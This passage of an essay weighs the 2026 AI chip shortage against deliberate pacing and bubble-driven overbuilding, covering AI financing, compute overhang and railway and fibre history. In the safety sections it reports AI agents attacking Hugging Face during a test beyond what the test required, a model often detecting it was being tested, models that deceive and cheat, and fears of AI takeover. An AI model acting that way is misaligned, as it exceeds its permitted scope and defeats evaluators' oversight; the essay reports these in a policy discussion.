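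Leases add obligations that are harder to see. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that Moody's, a credit rating agency, counted $969 billion of future data centre lease payments at the five largest American hyperscalers at the end of 2025. Of that, $662 billion, equal to 113% of the companies' adjusted debt, was for leases that had not yet begun, which American accounting rules keep off the balance sheet. An investor who looks only at the balance sheet therefore ignores the pipeline, as the careless builders in the simulation did.

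Some companies also sign short leases and guarantee the building's value. If they leave and the building is worth less than agreed, they pay the difference. Meta has given a $28 billion guarantee of this kind, and such guarantees don't appear as liabilities. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. That is far more than the sum of Moody's figures, presumably because the Bank includes other commitments and a further year of deals.

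Suppliers are also funding their own customers. A chipmaker or cloud company invests in an AI company, which uses the money to buy the investor's chips or rent its computers. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 such deals that the IMF has reviewed since 2023. The deals provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Even if the AI companies spent all the money they received on meeting these promises, they would still need about $450 billion from customers or new investors.

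If one of those AI companies failed, an investor could lose its stake and its expected sales at once, and lenders' loans could lose value. Nvidia is especially exposed because it finances data centres built around its own chips, as Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026) reports. It also backs other companies' obligations, which has led some to talk of a "Bank of Nvidia", according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). In November SpaceX raised $32 billion of debt to fund access to chips.

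The shortage kept purchases, and the borrowing to pay for them, well below what Baker's $2 trillion of processor sales would have required. But it also raised prices, so some of the borrowed money paid for expensive memory. A company that buys at the peak of a shortage will later compete with companies that bought the same equipment for less. The shipowners Greenwood and Hanson studied made this mistake when they overpaid for ships in booms.

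### What the central banks and the markets expect

The IMF has become more worried in a year about the damage an AI market correction could do. In October 2025 its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that companies were funding the AI boom mostly with equity, so a correction need not spread through the financial system. A year later, the IMF warned that growing debt could make a correction worse by forcing investors to sell. It gave the example of the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which in July 2026 lost money on AI shares it had bought with borrowed money. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell.

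The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread to another. Central banks issue such warnings as part of their job, and the Bank did not predict a crash. It also expects the industry to need more financing in 2027.

By then AI shares had already fallen sharply. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 11.6%. Prices then partly recovered, and the Bank found little effect on other markets.

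The fall is poor evidence of a glut because it coincided with other shocks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal, and the Democrats' win in the midterm elections made investors fear tighter rules on data centres.

Scarce chips can't keep share prices steady, because TSMC can limit how many processors companies buy without limiting what investors pay for shares in the companies that make them. A shortage may even inflate those prices if investors expect high profits to last. But in November 2026, Nvidia's shares cost about 12 times its forecast earnings for the next year, the lowest multiple since 2012, which suggests that investors doubted either the forecast or the profits that would follow.

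Borrowing costs could act as another governor, because the industry's loans get more expensive if it borrows faster. The Bank of England thinks the AI industry's demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world. Private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders to companies, are also becoming more selective about lending to data centres.

Lenders can change their minds much faster than builders can. If credit dried up in 2027, developers would cancel data centres within months, while chip and memory factories that were nearly finished would probably still open. TSMC has enough cash to help it through a slump. Neoclouds and AI startups that have promised to pay for years of compute have much less protection, and the value of many suppliers' investments depends on those promises.

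## The case for slower and smoother growth

Investors, workers and safety researchers might all welcome a slower AI boom, but they want different things to slow down. Investors care about spending, workers about how fast firms adopt AI, and safety researchers about how fast AI systems gain new abilities. A chip shortage limits spending and how much people can use AI, but its effect on abilities is much less certain, so a shortage supports the financial case for slower growth more than the safety case.

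### Less waste and steadier funding

The financial argument, which is mostly Baker's, starts from the fact that processors go out of date whether or not anyone uses them. Suppose customers need 60 more units each year for four years. One industry buys 60 a year, while another buys 120 in each of the first two years and then nothing. Both buy 240, but the second has an average of 60 units idle over the four years. If a processor is useful for five years from the day it arrives, that industry has wasted a fifth of the useful life of its processors. Its suppliers also get no orders for two years. A slump like this can cause the next shortage, as the memory makers' long pause in building shows.

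Smoother growth should also keep investors willing to fund AI. Nvidia's Blackwell processors were late in 2024, and Baker says in Versolexis that progress would have stopped for about 18 months if developers hadn't learned to train models to reason. He asks his host to imagine what that would have done to markets. He had also feared an "air gap" of perhaps three quarters, in which companies had paid for their Blackwells but were using them to train models, which earns nothing until customers use those models. A company that adds processors gradually has less money tied up at such times.

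This argument holds only if the shortage lowers peak spending rather than postponing it, which it may not do in memory and power equipment. Slower growth also need not mean less AI, since an industry that grew steadily for ten years could end up with more compute than one that crashed in 2028 and lost its lenders.

### Time for people and institutions to adjust

The social argument is that people and institutions can adapt to AI, but only at a certain speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Electricity regulation is a good example. About 17 months will pass between FERC's order on large users and the first window for PJM's faster study. If the length of the tasks that AI can do keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about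 19-fold in that time.

Firms can move much faster than regulators. Baker said in December 2025 that AI was already doing more than half of customer support at some technically advanced companies. He also described C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker, which used to take 15 to 45 minutes to quote a price and answered only 60% of requests. With AI, it answered all of them in seconds. Although these are an investor's success stories and leave out how many people lost their jobs, they show how quickly AI can take over a task.

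If AI replaces jobs slowly, firms can dismiss fewer people because some workers leave each year anyway. Suppose a firm has 100 support staff, a tenth of them leave each year, and AI eventually does half the work. If the change takes seven years, the firm can avoid dismissals by not replacing those who leave. If it takes two years, only 19 people will have left on their own, and the firm has to dismiss 31. The same number of jobs disappears either way. The drawback of a slower change is that customers wait longer for a cheaper service.

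Electricity users would also benefit from slower construction where new data centres push up their bills, because utilities would have time to add supply first. A chip shortage would help these users, but a power shortage would not, because it is what raises their bills.

Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Scarce compute slows adoption, because rationing and high prices mean that people keep doing some work that AI could have done. This holds even if the best models improve as fast as ever. But the firms that can still afford compute in a shortage tend to be large, and they also employ the most people whom AI might replace.

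### Time for safety work

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, published by OpenAI in 2023, set out an early version of the safety argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. OpenAI treated the date of the first AGI separately from the speed at which more powerful systems would follow it, called takeoff. Many of its staff thought an early AGI and a slow takeoff would be the safest combination. A slow takeoff would leave time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt, and an early AGI would probably make takeoff slower because of "less of a compute overhang". OpenAI also thought the world's institutions would need more capability and experience before they could make complex decisions about AGI.

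OpenAI treated the limited supply of chips as a reason to hurry, because it preferred to reach AGI while the world still had few of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes how the company later stopped expecting one dramatic breakthrough and came to see AGI as the result of steady improvements.

Extra time is useful only if researchers have something to study. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, researchers working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and that much of their theoretical work came to little. Amodei similarly thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But by his account, the models of 2026 can deceive,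 cheat and attack computer systems, and researchers can learn a great deal from them.

### What the 2026 calls ask for

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The signatories argue that AI may soon accelerate beyond anyone's control and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They don't mention shortages of chips or power.

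Sam Altman went a little further in an interview around the same time, saying the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden around these new capability levels" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test that didn't require it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

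An Anthropic co-founder proposed that each company give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed on its own to giving evaluators this access. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants the time used for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

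His follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The main physical limit in Amodei's plan is a deliberate restriction on China's chip supply. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that democracies have "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He wants regulation for American companies.

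### The compute overhang objection

A slowdown caused by scarce chips could be followed by a sharp jump in AI progress. If methods keep improving during the shortage, each new chip will do more when supply recovers, and safety researchers might then have less time than they would have had with steady growth. This is the worry about a compute overhang, a stock of compute that could suddenly go into use.

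The danger depends on why growth slowed. During a deliberate pause in training, factories keep making chips, so developers have a large stock to use as soon as the pause ends. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a moratorium on large training runs directly increases this overhang. A chip shortage leaves no such stock, though better methods, unspent money and unmet demand still accumulate.

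In the earlier illustration, effective compute normally grows 15x a year, but only 7.5x in a shortage if methods keep improving 3x. That shortage can be compared with a government ban on new frontier training. In this comparison, the shortage lasts two years and supply catches up completely in the third. The ban also lasts two years, but chipmaking and research on methods continue as before.

| Growth of effective compute | No slowdown | Shortage | Pause in training |
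|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 15x | 7.5x | None |
| Year 2 | 15x | 7.5x | None |
| Year 3 | 15x | 60x | 3,375x |
| All three years | 3,375x | 3,375x | 3,375x |
| Doublings in year 3 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 11.7 |

Progress in the third year is one and a half times as fast as normal after the shortage and three times as fast after the pause. After the pause, most of that progress could come within months, as soon as the first large training runs finish. A shortage therefore also leaves an overhang, but a much smaller one than a pause does.

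The table also suggests a reply, since neither slowdown brings AI to a higher level by the end of the third year than it would have reached anyway, and AI is less capable in the meantime. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* says that people who raise the objection often don't make clear whether they think a pause would do harm or would just help less than it seems to. These numbers support the milder claim, that it would help less. To show harm, a critic has to argue that the time lost in the third year was worth more than the time gained in the first two.

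Growth in the third year after a shortage would probably be gentler than the table suggests, because catching up completely would mean 20 times as much compute in a single year, and a TSMC factory needs one or two years after opening to reach full output. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* cites hardware shortages as very strong evidence against a sudden jump that removes nearly every obstacle to superhuman AI. A commenter on the post drew the opposite conclusion. If chips became four times better with each of three new generations during a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. But that is what one buyer could get, and if every AI company tried to spend its billion in the same month, they would bid up the price of the same limited number of chips.

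Methods may also improve more slowly when researchers have fewer chips for experiments, which would shrink the overhang from either kind of slowdown.

The objection is stronger if only one input, such as memory, remains scarce, because stockpiles of the others would all come into use at once when its supply recovers. A company can also move processors from serving customers to training within days, whatever the state of the market.

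Critics also have a reasonable case that time is worth more later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* argues that a year during takeoff is more useful than a year before it, so it may be worth giving up time now to gain time then. A shortage in 2026 that ends in 2027 or 2028 does the opposite, giving more time now and less later. According to Rodriguez, one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself without people as soon as 2027. If he is right, the chip shortage would be easing just when a limit would be most useful.

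OpenAI's 2023 argument partly supports the case for scarcity. When AI systems can first do the work of AI researchers, the number of copies developers can run will depend on how many chips exist, and a shortage before then keeps that number down. The shortage also does not bring AGI forward, whereas OpenAI's preference for an early arrival would have done so.

### A shortage compared with a chosen slowdown

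A deliberate slowdown would target the most dangerous work, which a shortage of power or chips can't do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers some tentative designs from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. One rule would require each company to use at least, say, 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because few companies would want to publish work that helps their rivals build better models.

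The table shows an invented company with a million processors. In the middle column, the company can get only half that many and cuts everything equally.

| Use of processors | Before | In a shortage | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 400,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| Making models more capable | 550,000 | 275,000 | 50,000 |
| Safety research | 50,000 | 25,000 | 250,000 |

The rule cuts work on new capabilities by more than nine-tenths and gives customers more compute than before. The shortage halves safety research and leaves over five times as many processors on capabilities work as the rule does. Lifland and colleagues also suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. No shortage could have that effect, because a company with few chips will put its newest model on AI research first.

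Real companies don't cut everything equally. Baker describes a constant fight over processors, in which the people responsible for revenue resent every one that goes to researchers. If they win, a shortage shifts compute from training towards customers, much as the rule would. But safety research brings in no revenue either, so it may lose processors as well. There is little sign that the largest companies have left their researchers short of compute. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026), though some of the experiments may have been small.

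Scarcity also favours the richest buyers, but critics make the same complaint about deliberate pacing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies. It also notes that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, which calls Accenture's independence into question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The complaint is therefore little reason to prefer deliberate pacing to scarcity.

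The dates of the two calls for pacing are harder for supporters of scarcity to explain. The July statement and Amodei's essay both appeared during the shortage, when processor rents were still rising. This suggests that many of the people building AI did not think scarce chips were slowing it enough to make it safe.

### The best reply for natural limits

Supporters of natural limits can object that this compares a real shortage with a rule that doesn't exist. Baker calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company is terrified that it will be "gone forever" if it slows down and its competitors don't. Microsoft held back for about six weeks in 2025, and he thinks it regrets doing so. OpenAI changed its safety framework that year so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI released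 GPT-6 Astra even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, partly because it often detected that it was being tested.

Governments have not been keen to step in. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Companies have not given their evaluators the full access they promised, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports most of what Amodei wants from legislation, but worries that a company could easily game a required risk report.

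A shortage of chips or power can slow AI without a treaty, a president's support or good behaviour by companies. A company could get around a rule by passing off capabilities work as safety research, but it can't train a model without the chips. So even a weak and badly aimed limit may slow AI more than a well-designed rule that no government adopts.

Scarcity could also make it easier to adopt a rule requiring companies to use 70% of their compute to serve customers. When rents are high, such a rule costs a company less because customers pay well for the compute. Inspectors would also have fewer spare processors to track down. But much of the new chip capacity opens in 2027 and 2028, which leaves perhaps two years to pass the rule while chips are still scarce.

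## The case for building fast and too much

Supporters of slower growth see the chip factories due in 2027 and 2028 as a deadline. Others want more of those factories, and sooner, even if some end up empty. They argue that a boom leaves behind equipment and ideas that cautious investors would not have paid for, and that a shortage does harm too. History partly supports them, but AI companies spend much of their money on processors, which wear out far sooner than railways.

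### Why a bubble might be worth its losses

The economist Carlota Perez gave the best-known version of the argument in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. As Ben Thompson summarises it in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, a major technology starts with an installation phase, when excited investors pay for more infrastructure than demand can justify. Then the bubble bursts, and a deployment period follows in which the rest of the economy puts the infrastructure to use. Similar crashes accompanied the Industrial Revolution, railways, electricity and cars.

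The crash helps because it makes the infrastructure cheap. If a company spends $100 million on a cable and needs to earn 10% a year on it, it has to charge its customers $10 million a year on top of its running costs. If it goes bankrupt and someone else buys the cable for $10 million, the new owner needs only $1 million a year to earn the same return.

Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber describe a second benefit in their book *Boom*, which Thompson quotes at length. They argue that a certain kind of bubble coordinates investment. When investors believe that the future will be very different from the past, each part of that future they build makes the other parts less risky. In the 1990s, internet providers and search engines made online shops a better idea, and the shops' advertising paid for free websites that gave people a reason to go online.

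Suppose a power company, a chipmaker and a software firm can each invest 40. Each gets back 100 if the other two also invest, and nothing otherwise. If each company thinks the other two each have a 60% chance of investing, the chance that both will is 36%. The expected return is then 36, less than the 40 invested, so nobody invests. If excitement raises the 60% to 70%, the expected return rises to 49 and all three invest, which justifies their optimism about each other. But if the software finds no customers, all three lose their money.

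Thompson cites virtual reality as an example of what happens without a bubble. Meta's virtual reality division had taken in $10.8 billion since late 2020 against costs of $83.2 billion. He wonders whether many competing startups would have got further than a few large companies did.

Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites an estimate by the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The rest went to others, mostly consumers. If AI follows the same pattern, investors could lose a fortune on something that benefits society. However, Nordhaus's estimate covers only innovations, and a boom also pays for plenty of things that aren't innovative, such as unneeded data centres, which don't benefit consumers in the same proportion.

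### Thompson's bubble, and why he stopped believing in it

In November 2025 Thompson was sure that AI was a bubble. OpenAI had agreed to about $1.4 trillion of deals while reporting $13 billion of revenue. He expected a crash, probably with a recession, and hoped the bubble would leave behind chip factories and power plants.

The factories appealed to him because they would make the United States less dependent on Taiwan. He was even keener on new power plants. American electricity generation had hardly grown in two decades, and he thought people hadn't invented many things because power had never been nearly free. If speculators went bankrupt after building solar or nuclear plants, which cost little to run, the next owners could sell electricity very cheaply. He also doubted that, in calmer times, anyone would have funded the startups working on new kinds of chips and lithography machines.

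By March 2026 he had changed his mind. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) argues that AI is not in a bubble because agents have transformed the demand for compute. Reasoning models had already increased the compute used for each answer, and the agents of late 2025 could work for hours, calling a model many times and testing the results themselves. One person can direct several agents, so demand could rise sharply even if few people learn to use them. Companies are also much more willing than consumers to pay for productivity.

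He now thought the hyperscalers were budgeting to serve customers they were already turning away. Those customers are good evidence of demand in early 2026, but weaker evidence of demand in 2028, when many of the new chip factories open. He admitted that his change of mind might be a warning sign, since he had long believed that the time to worry about a bubble is when everyone stops worrying.

Not everyone agreed with him. The next day the investor Paul Kedrosky appeared on a podcast hosted by the journalist Derek Thompson, who had also begun to doubt that AI was a bubble. In the episode, *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), Kedrosky says that canals, railways, rural electrification and fibre all ended in overbuilding, and that AI would be the first exception in modern economic history if it did not. He considers AI both extremely important and a bubble. The economist Servaas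 Storm, who is more pessimistic about the technology itself, argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025) that the strategy of adding ever more data and compute must fail and that the data centre bubble will pop.

### The costs of a shortage

A person can want faster construction without wanting a bubble. Shortages reduce companies' sales, raise prices for users, and leave useful work undone. The total loss is easy to exaggerate, though, because most of what users overpay goes to the processors' owners.

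Suppose that providing a processor costs its owner $2 an hour. Users would rent 100 processors at $4 an hour, 150 at $2, and 200 if they were free, with demand changing steadily between those prices. The table shows the hourly results. Users' gain is the value of the work to them minus the rent.

| | Shortage | Enough | Glut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Rent | $4 | $2 | $0 |
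| Users' gain | $200 | $450 | $800 |
| Owners' profit | $200 | $0 | −$400 |
| Total | $400 | $450 | $400 |

The shortage and the glut are equally wasteful here, but users do four times as well in the glut. This explains much of the disagreement about overbuilding, since people who want AI to be cheap and widely available should prefer too many processors, while people who own processors should prefer too few.

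The case for a glut is stronger if AI also benefits people who don't pay for it. If each processor in use provides them with $1 of benefit an hour, the totals become $500 for the shortage and $600 for both the right amount and the glut. The argument for building too much rather than too little therefore depends on these wider benefits, which are hard to measure in advance.

The table also suggests that the shortage costs hyperscalers less than their complaints imply. During the shortage, any one owner could add a processor for $2 and rent it out for $4, so each sees itself losing sales. If they all expanded, the rent would fall, which would help customers but eliminate most of the extra profit. Thompson's guess that the shortage could cost hyperscalers hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028 is therefore probably too high.

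Company leaders have said that they would build aggressively. On earnings calls in late October 2025, which Stratechery quotes, Jassy said that Amazon would keep being "very aggressive investing in capacity". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company kept building for what it thought was an aggressive forecast and then finding that it could profitably use more. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, was very confident that the company would need all its new space and power over the following 15 to 20 years. All three expressed confidence that demand would prevent an overbuild, and none of them welcomed one in these remarks.

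Kedrosky suggests that a company might knowingly overspend in the hope of outlasting its competitors. Railway builders put up with losses because each expected to be one of the few survivors and to buy up the rest. He hears the same hope in AI, and says that Amodei expects only one, two or perhaps three companies to remain. If several companies each plan on being the survivor, together they will build too much, even if each company's plan is sensible.

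### Competition with China

Politicians often defend building fast by pointing to China, as Trump did when he said that whoever wins AI wins. A shortage at TSMC might help China catch up, because it would slow the American companies that depend on TSMC but not Huawei, which can't buy from TSMC and has to develop other sources anyway.

The effect may be modest. In the earlier example, American compute tripled each year, Chinese compute doubled, and the gap widened by about two months a year. If a shortage cut American growth to 2.5x a year and left Chinese growth unchanged, the gap would still widen by a little over one month a year. This difference matters more if a small lead at the critical moment decides who controls the technology. Anyone who wants more time for safety work would count slower American progress as a benefit.

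Thompson sees a risk in racing ahead. Chinese missiles could destroy TSMC's factories without an invasion, and he reasons that this would be China's best move if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage. He therefore wants China to keep buying Nvidia's chips and to have access to TSMC, so that it has a reason to leave the factories alone, though he would ban sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese factories. Amodei, by contrast, called selling Nvidia's advanced chips to China "crazy". Both consider chips strategically vital but disagree about selling them to China, so competition with China doesn't point to one policy.

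More factories in the United States would make sense under either view. The strongest national security argument for overbuilding is that a government might reasonably accept some idle factory capacity to avoid depending on Taiwan.

### What the railway mania left behind

The British railway mania of the 1840s is the favourite example of a useful bubble. Much of the evidence is in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) by Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies the history of technology bubbles.

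Parliament authorised 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction took years, so spending did not peak until 1847, when it reached about £44 million against a national budget of about £50 million. By 1850 Parliament was authorising just 8 miles. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) puts total investment in the 1840s mania at 15% to 20% of a year's GDP, the equivalent of $3 trillion to $4 trillion in the United States today. The four hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2025 and 2026 comes to about $1.1 trillion.

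Investors implicitly expected railway revenue to grow from £6 million in 1845 to £60 million by 1850 or 1852, but it reached only £15 million in 1852. They had hoped for dividends of 10%, but ordinary shares paid an average of 1.83% in 1850, when safe government bonds paid 3% to 3.5%. Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had cost £50, risen to £120 and fallen to £20.

Yet the investors were right about the technology. By 1905 revenue was £109 million a year. If it grew steadily from 1852, it would have passed £60 million in about 1889, nearly forty years late, but the track was still there to generate that revenue.

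William Quinn, a historian of financial bubbles, told Harford that paying for railways through a bubble left Britain with a very inefficient network, and that much of Europe did better with central planning. Promoters often proposed two, three or four rival lines between the same towns. In the United States, Kedrosky says, companies eventually abandoned about half the track they had built in the peak periods of the mid-19th century. A bubble should therefore be compared with a network built more slowly and with better planning, which might have cost less and worked better, rather than with no railways at all, as supporters of bubbles tend to do.

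A bubble doesn't always ruin its investors. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes the British railway mania of the 1830s as wildly speculative but profitable. It seemed to have collapsed, but the lines succeeded within a few years. That success helped persuade people to invest in the bad railway bubble of the 1840s.

### What the fibre boom left behind

American companies spent on the order of $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks around 2000, according to Odlyzko. Relative to the size of the economy, that was far less than the railways cost. Most of the fibre was idle in June 2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*.

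The losses were much larger than the sum spent on fibre, because shareholders had bid up the whole industry. An index of communication-equipment makers fell 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, a loss of $793 billion, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Some of that loss only erased paper profits from the boom. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) cites an economist's estimate that falling spending on telecom equipment reduced American economic growth in 2001 by more than a third of a percentage point. The industry also cut tens of thousands of jobs.

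Customers gained from much lower prices. Deseret News reports that the price of a ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 conversations fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. Thompson thinks the fibre, which was effectively free after its builders went bankrupt, made today's internet possible.

There is less evidence than this story suggests that the fibre itself was later used. In a 2023 post to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko wrote that people in the industry had told him much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried data, because better fibre became available. But carriers had often buried four conduits (protective pipes) and filled only one, and some later pulled new fibre through the empty ones. He wanted real data on this but had none. If he is right, the money spent on the fibre was mostly wasted, but the trenches and conduits remained useful.

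The 95% figure also exaggerates how much money the companies wasted. Once a company has dug a trench, extra strands of fibre cost relatively little, and it doesn't buy the expensive equipment at each end until it needs it. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, found that the number of national networks had grown to 19 by 2001, but many consisted largely of routes leased from or swapped with competitors. Counting only the routes companies owned, the industry had the equivalent of eight equal-sized firms. Hogendorn concluded that the swaps and leases were excessive but the physical construction wasn't.

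Rapid growth in demand didn't save the builders. Internet traffic was roughly doubling every year, and Odlyzko says that Global Crossing, which laid a transatlantic cable, had planned for that rate. It was ruined mainly because competitors who believed in growth of 1,000% a year laid cables too. An AI company could also forecast demand correctly and still go bankrupt if its rivals build for a much larger market.

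Neither history shows what would have happened without the bubble, so neither proves that bubbles raise innovation or welfare. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) gives theoretical conditions under which one could. In its model, excessive optimism raises investment in AI equipment. If the optimism ends too early, the economy slides back to where it began. If it lasts until the stock of equipment passes a threshold, share prices can fall and the equipment will stay in place, with wages higher than before. The model shows that a bubble can do lasting good, but it doesn't show that this one will. It also implies that a bubble that bursts before the threshold could be the worst outcome, since investors bear the losses and the economy keeps none of the gain.

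### What would survive an AI crash

Railway track lasted for decades and conduits are still in use. AI companies are buying both long-lived and short-lived assets. Thompson says hyperscalers mostly spread the cost of processors over five years, while Hood expects data centre space and power to last 15 to 20 years. The solar plants in Newkirk and colleagues' analysis last 25 years.

The split of spending in the table is an assumption. As a rough check on the first row, Nvidia's latest quarterly data centre revenue of $107.6 billion equals about 60% of what the four hyperscalers planned to spend in an average quarter of 2026. Other companies buy from Nvidia too, but the hyperscalers also buy other processors. The last column is based on the assumption that each asset loses value evenly over its life.

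| Asset | Useful life | Share of each $100 spent | Value left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors and other electronics | About 5 years | $60 | $0 |
| Buildings and cooling | 15–20 years | $25 | $18 |
| Grid connections | 15–20 years or more | $5 | $4 |
| Power plants | About 25 years for solar | $10 | $8 |
| Chip factories | Often longer than the roughly 5 years over which some machines depreciate | About $9 more, spent by TSMC | Varies |

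About $30 of each $100 would be left after five years, nearly all of it in buildings and power. Far fewer people would admire the Victorian railway mania if 60% of the money had gone into locomotives that wore out in five years.

Developers can wait years for a grid connection, so an existing one may be worth much more than it cost. If a data centre goes bankrupt, its connection could be its most valuable asset.

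The power plants that Thompson hopes a crash would leave behind may be less useful than he expects. A solar farm built for one data centre in West Texas, with no grid connection, is of little use to anyone else unless a new tenant takes over the data centre or someone builds a power line to the farm. A gas plant would still need fuel. Many of the plants are still only planned, and a crash in 2027 would probably cancel them.

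Chip factories should do better, because TSMC's older production lines still have customers. A crash would lower the price of a factory's wafers without making the factory useless.

### How quickly do processors lose their value?

Thompson thinks even five years may be generous for a processor, because chips break down and newer ones do much more work. A company that buys $100 billion of processors deducts $20 billion a year from its reported profits if it assumes they last five years, and $33 billion if it assumes they last three.

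Rents for six-year-old A100s rose in 2026, which supported the longer estimate. But they rose during a shortage, and a glut would be a harder test of it.

Old processors can remain useful after they have become terrible investments. An H100 uses about 7 cents of grid electricity an hour. If its rent fell by 90%, from $2.40 to 24 cents an hour, the owner would probably keep it running, because switching it off would save only the 7 cents and some upkeep. Processors rented at that price are the cheap infrastructure Perez describes, though they would last a few years at most.

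Keeping old processors in use also depends on having spare power, because a shortage favours newer, more efficient chips. A crash that left plenty of empty, powered halls would therefore keep old processors running for longer than a boom would.

### Debt, lost trust and a funding drought

The most common objection to bubbles concerns debt. Quinn observes that a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as they did in the 1840s. The fibre boom was more dangerous because telecom companies owed $650 billion, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*. Kedrosky considers AI particularly fragile because it combines loose credit, property, new technology and government policy, the ingredients of earlier American infrastructure bubbles. Participants can together build too much even if each acts sensibly, as a property investor may when signing a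 lease with a hyperscaler with excellent credit.

The AI boom's main sponsors are among the most profitable companies in history, but that is a weaker defense of the boom now than it was in 2025. Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending, which was $380 billion in 2025 and was due to roughly double. Companies across the economy depend on hyperscalers' cloud services, so a crash that bankrupted hyperscalers would be much worse than one that bankrupted only speculative startups.

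Bubbles also damage trust, partly because they attract fraud. George Hudson, the "railway king" of the 1840s, paid dividends to existing shareholders out of money he had raised from new ones. Investors then avoided ordinary railway shares for years. Odlyzko writes that by 1860 nobody wanted to invest in railways, even though everybody wanted to have them.

Investors' distrust changed how promoters financed railways more than it stopped them from building. Investors kept buying railway bonds and preference shares, which had a prior claim on profits and had kept paying about 5%. Another mania in the 1860s added about 5,000 miles, roughly half of the network's growth between 1860 and 1914. But to get round the distrust, promoters hid how much they were borrowing, which contributed to the crashes of 1866 and 1867.

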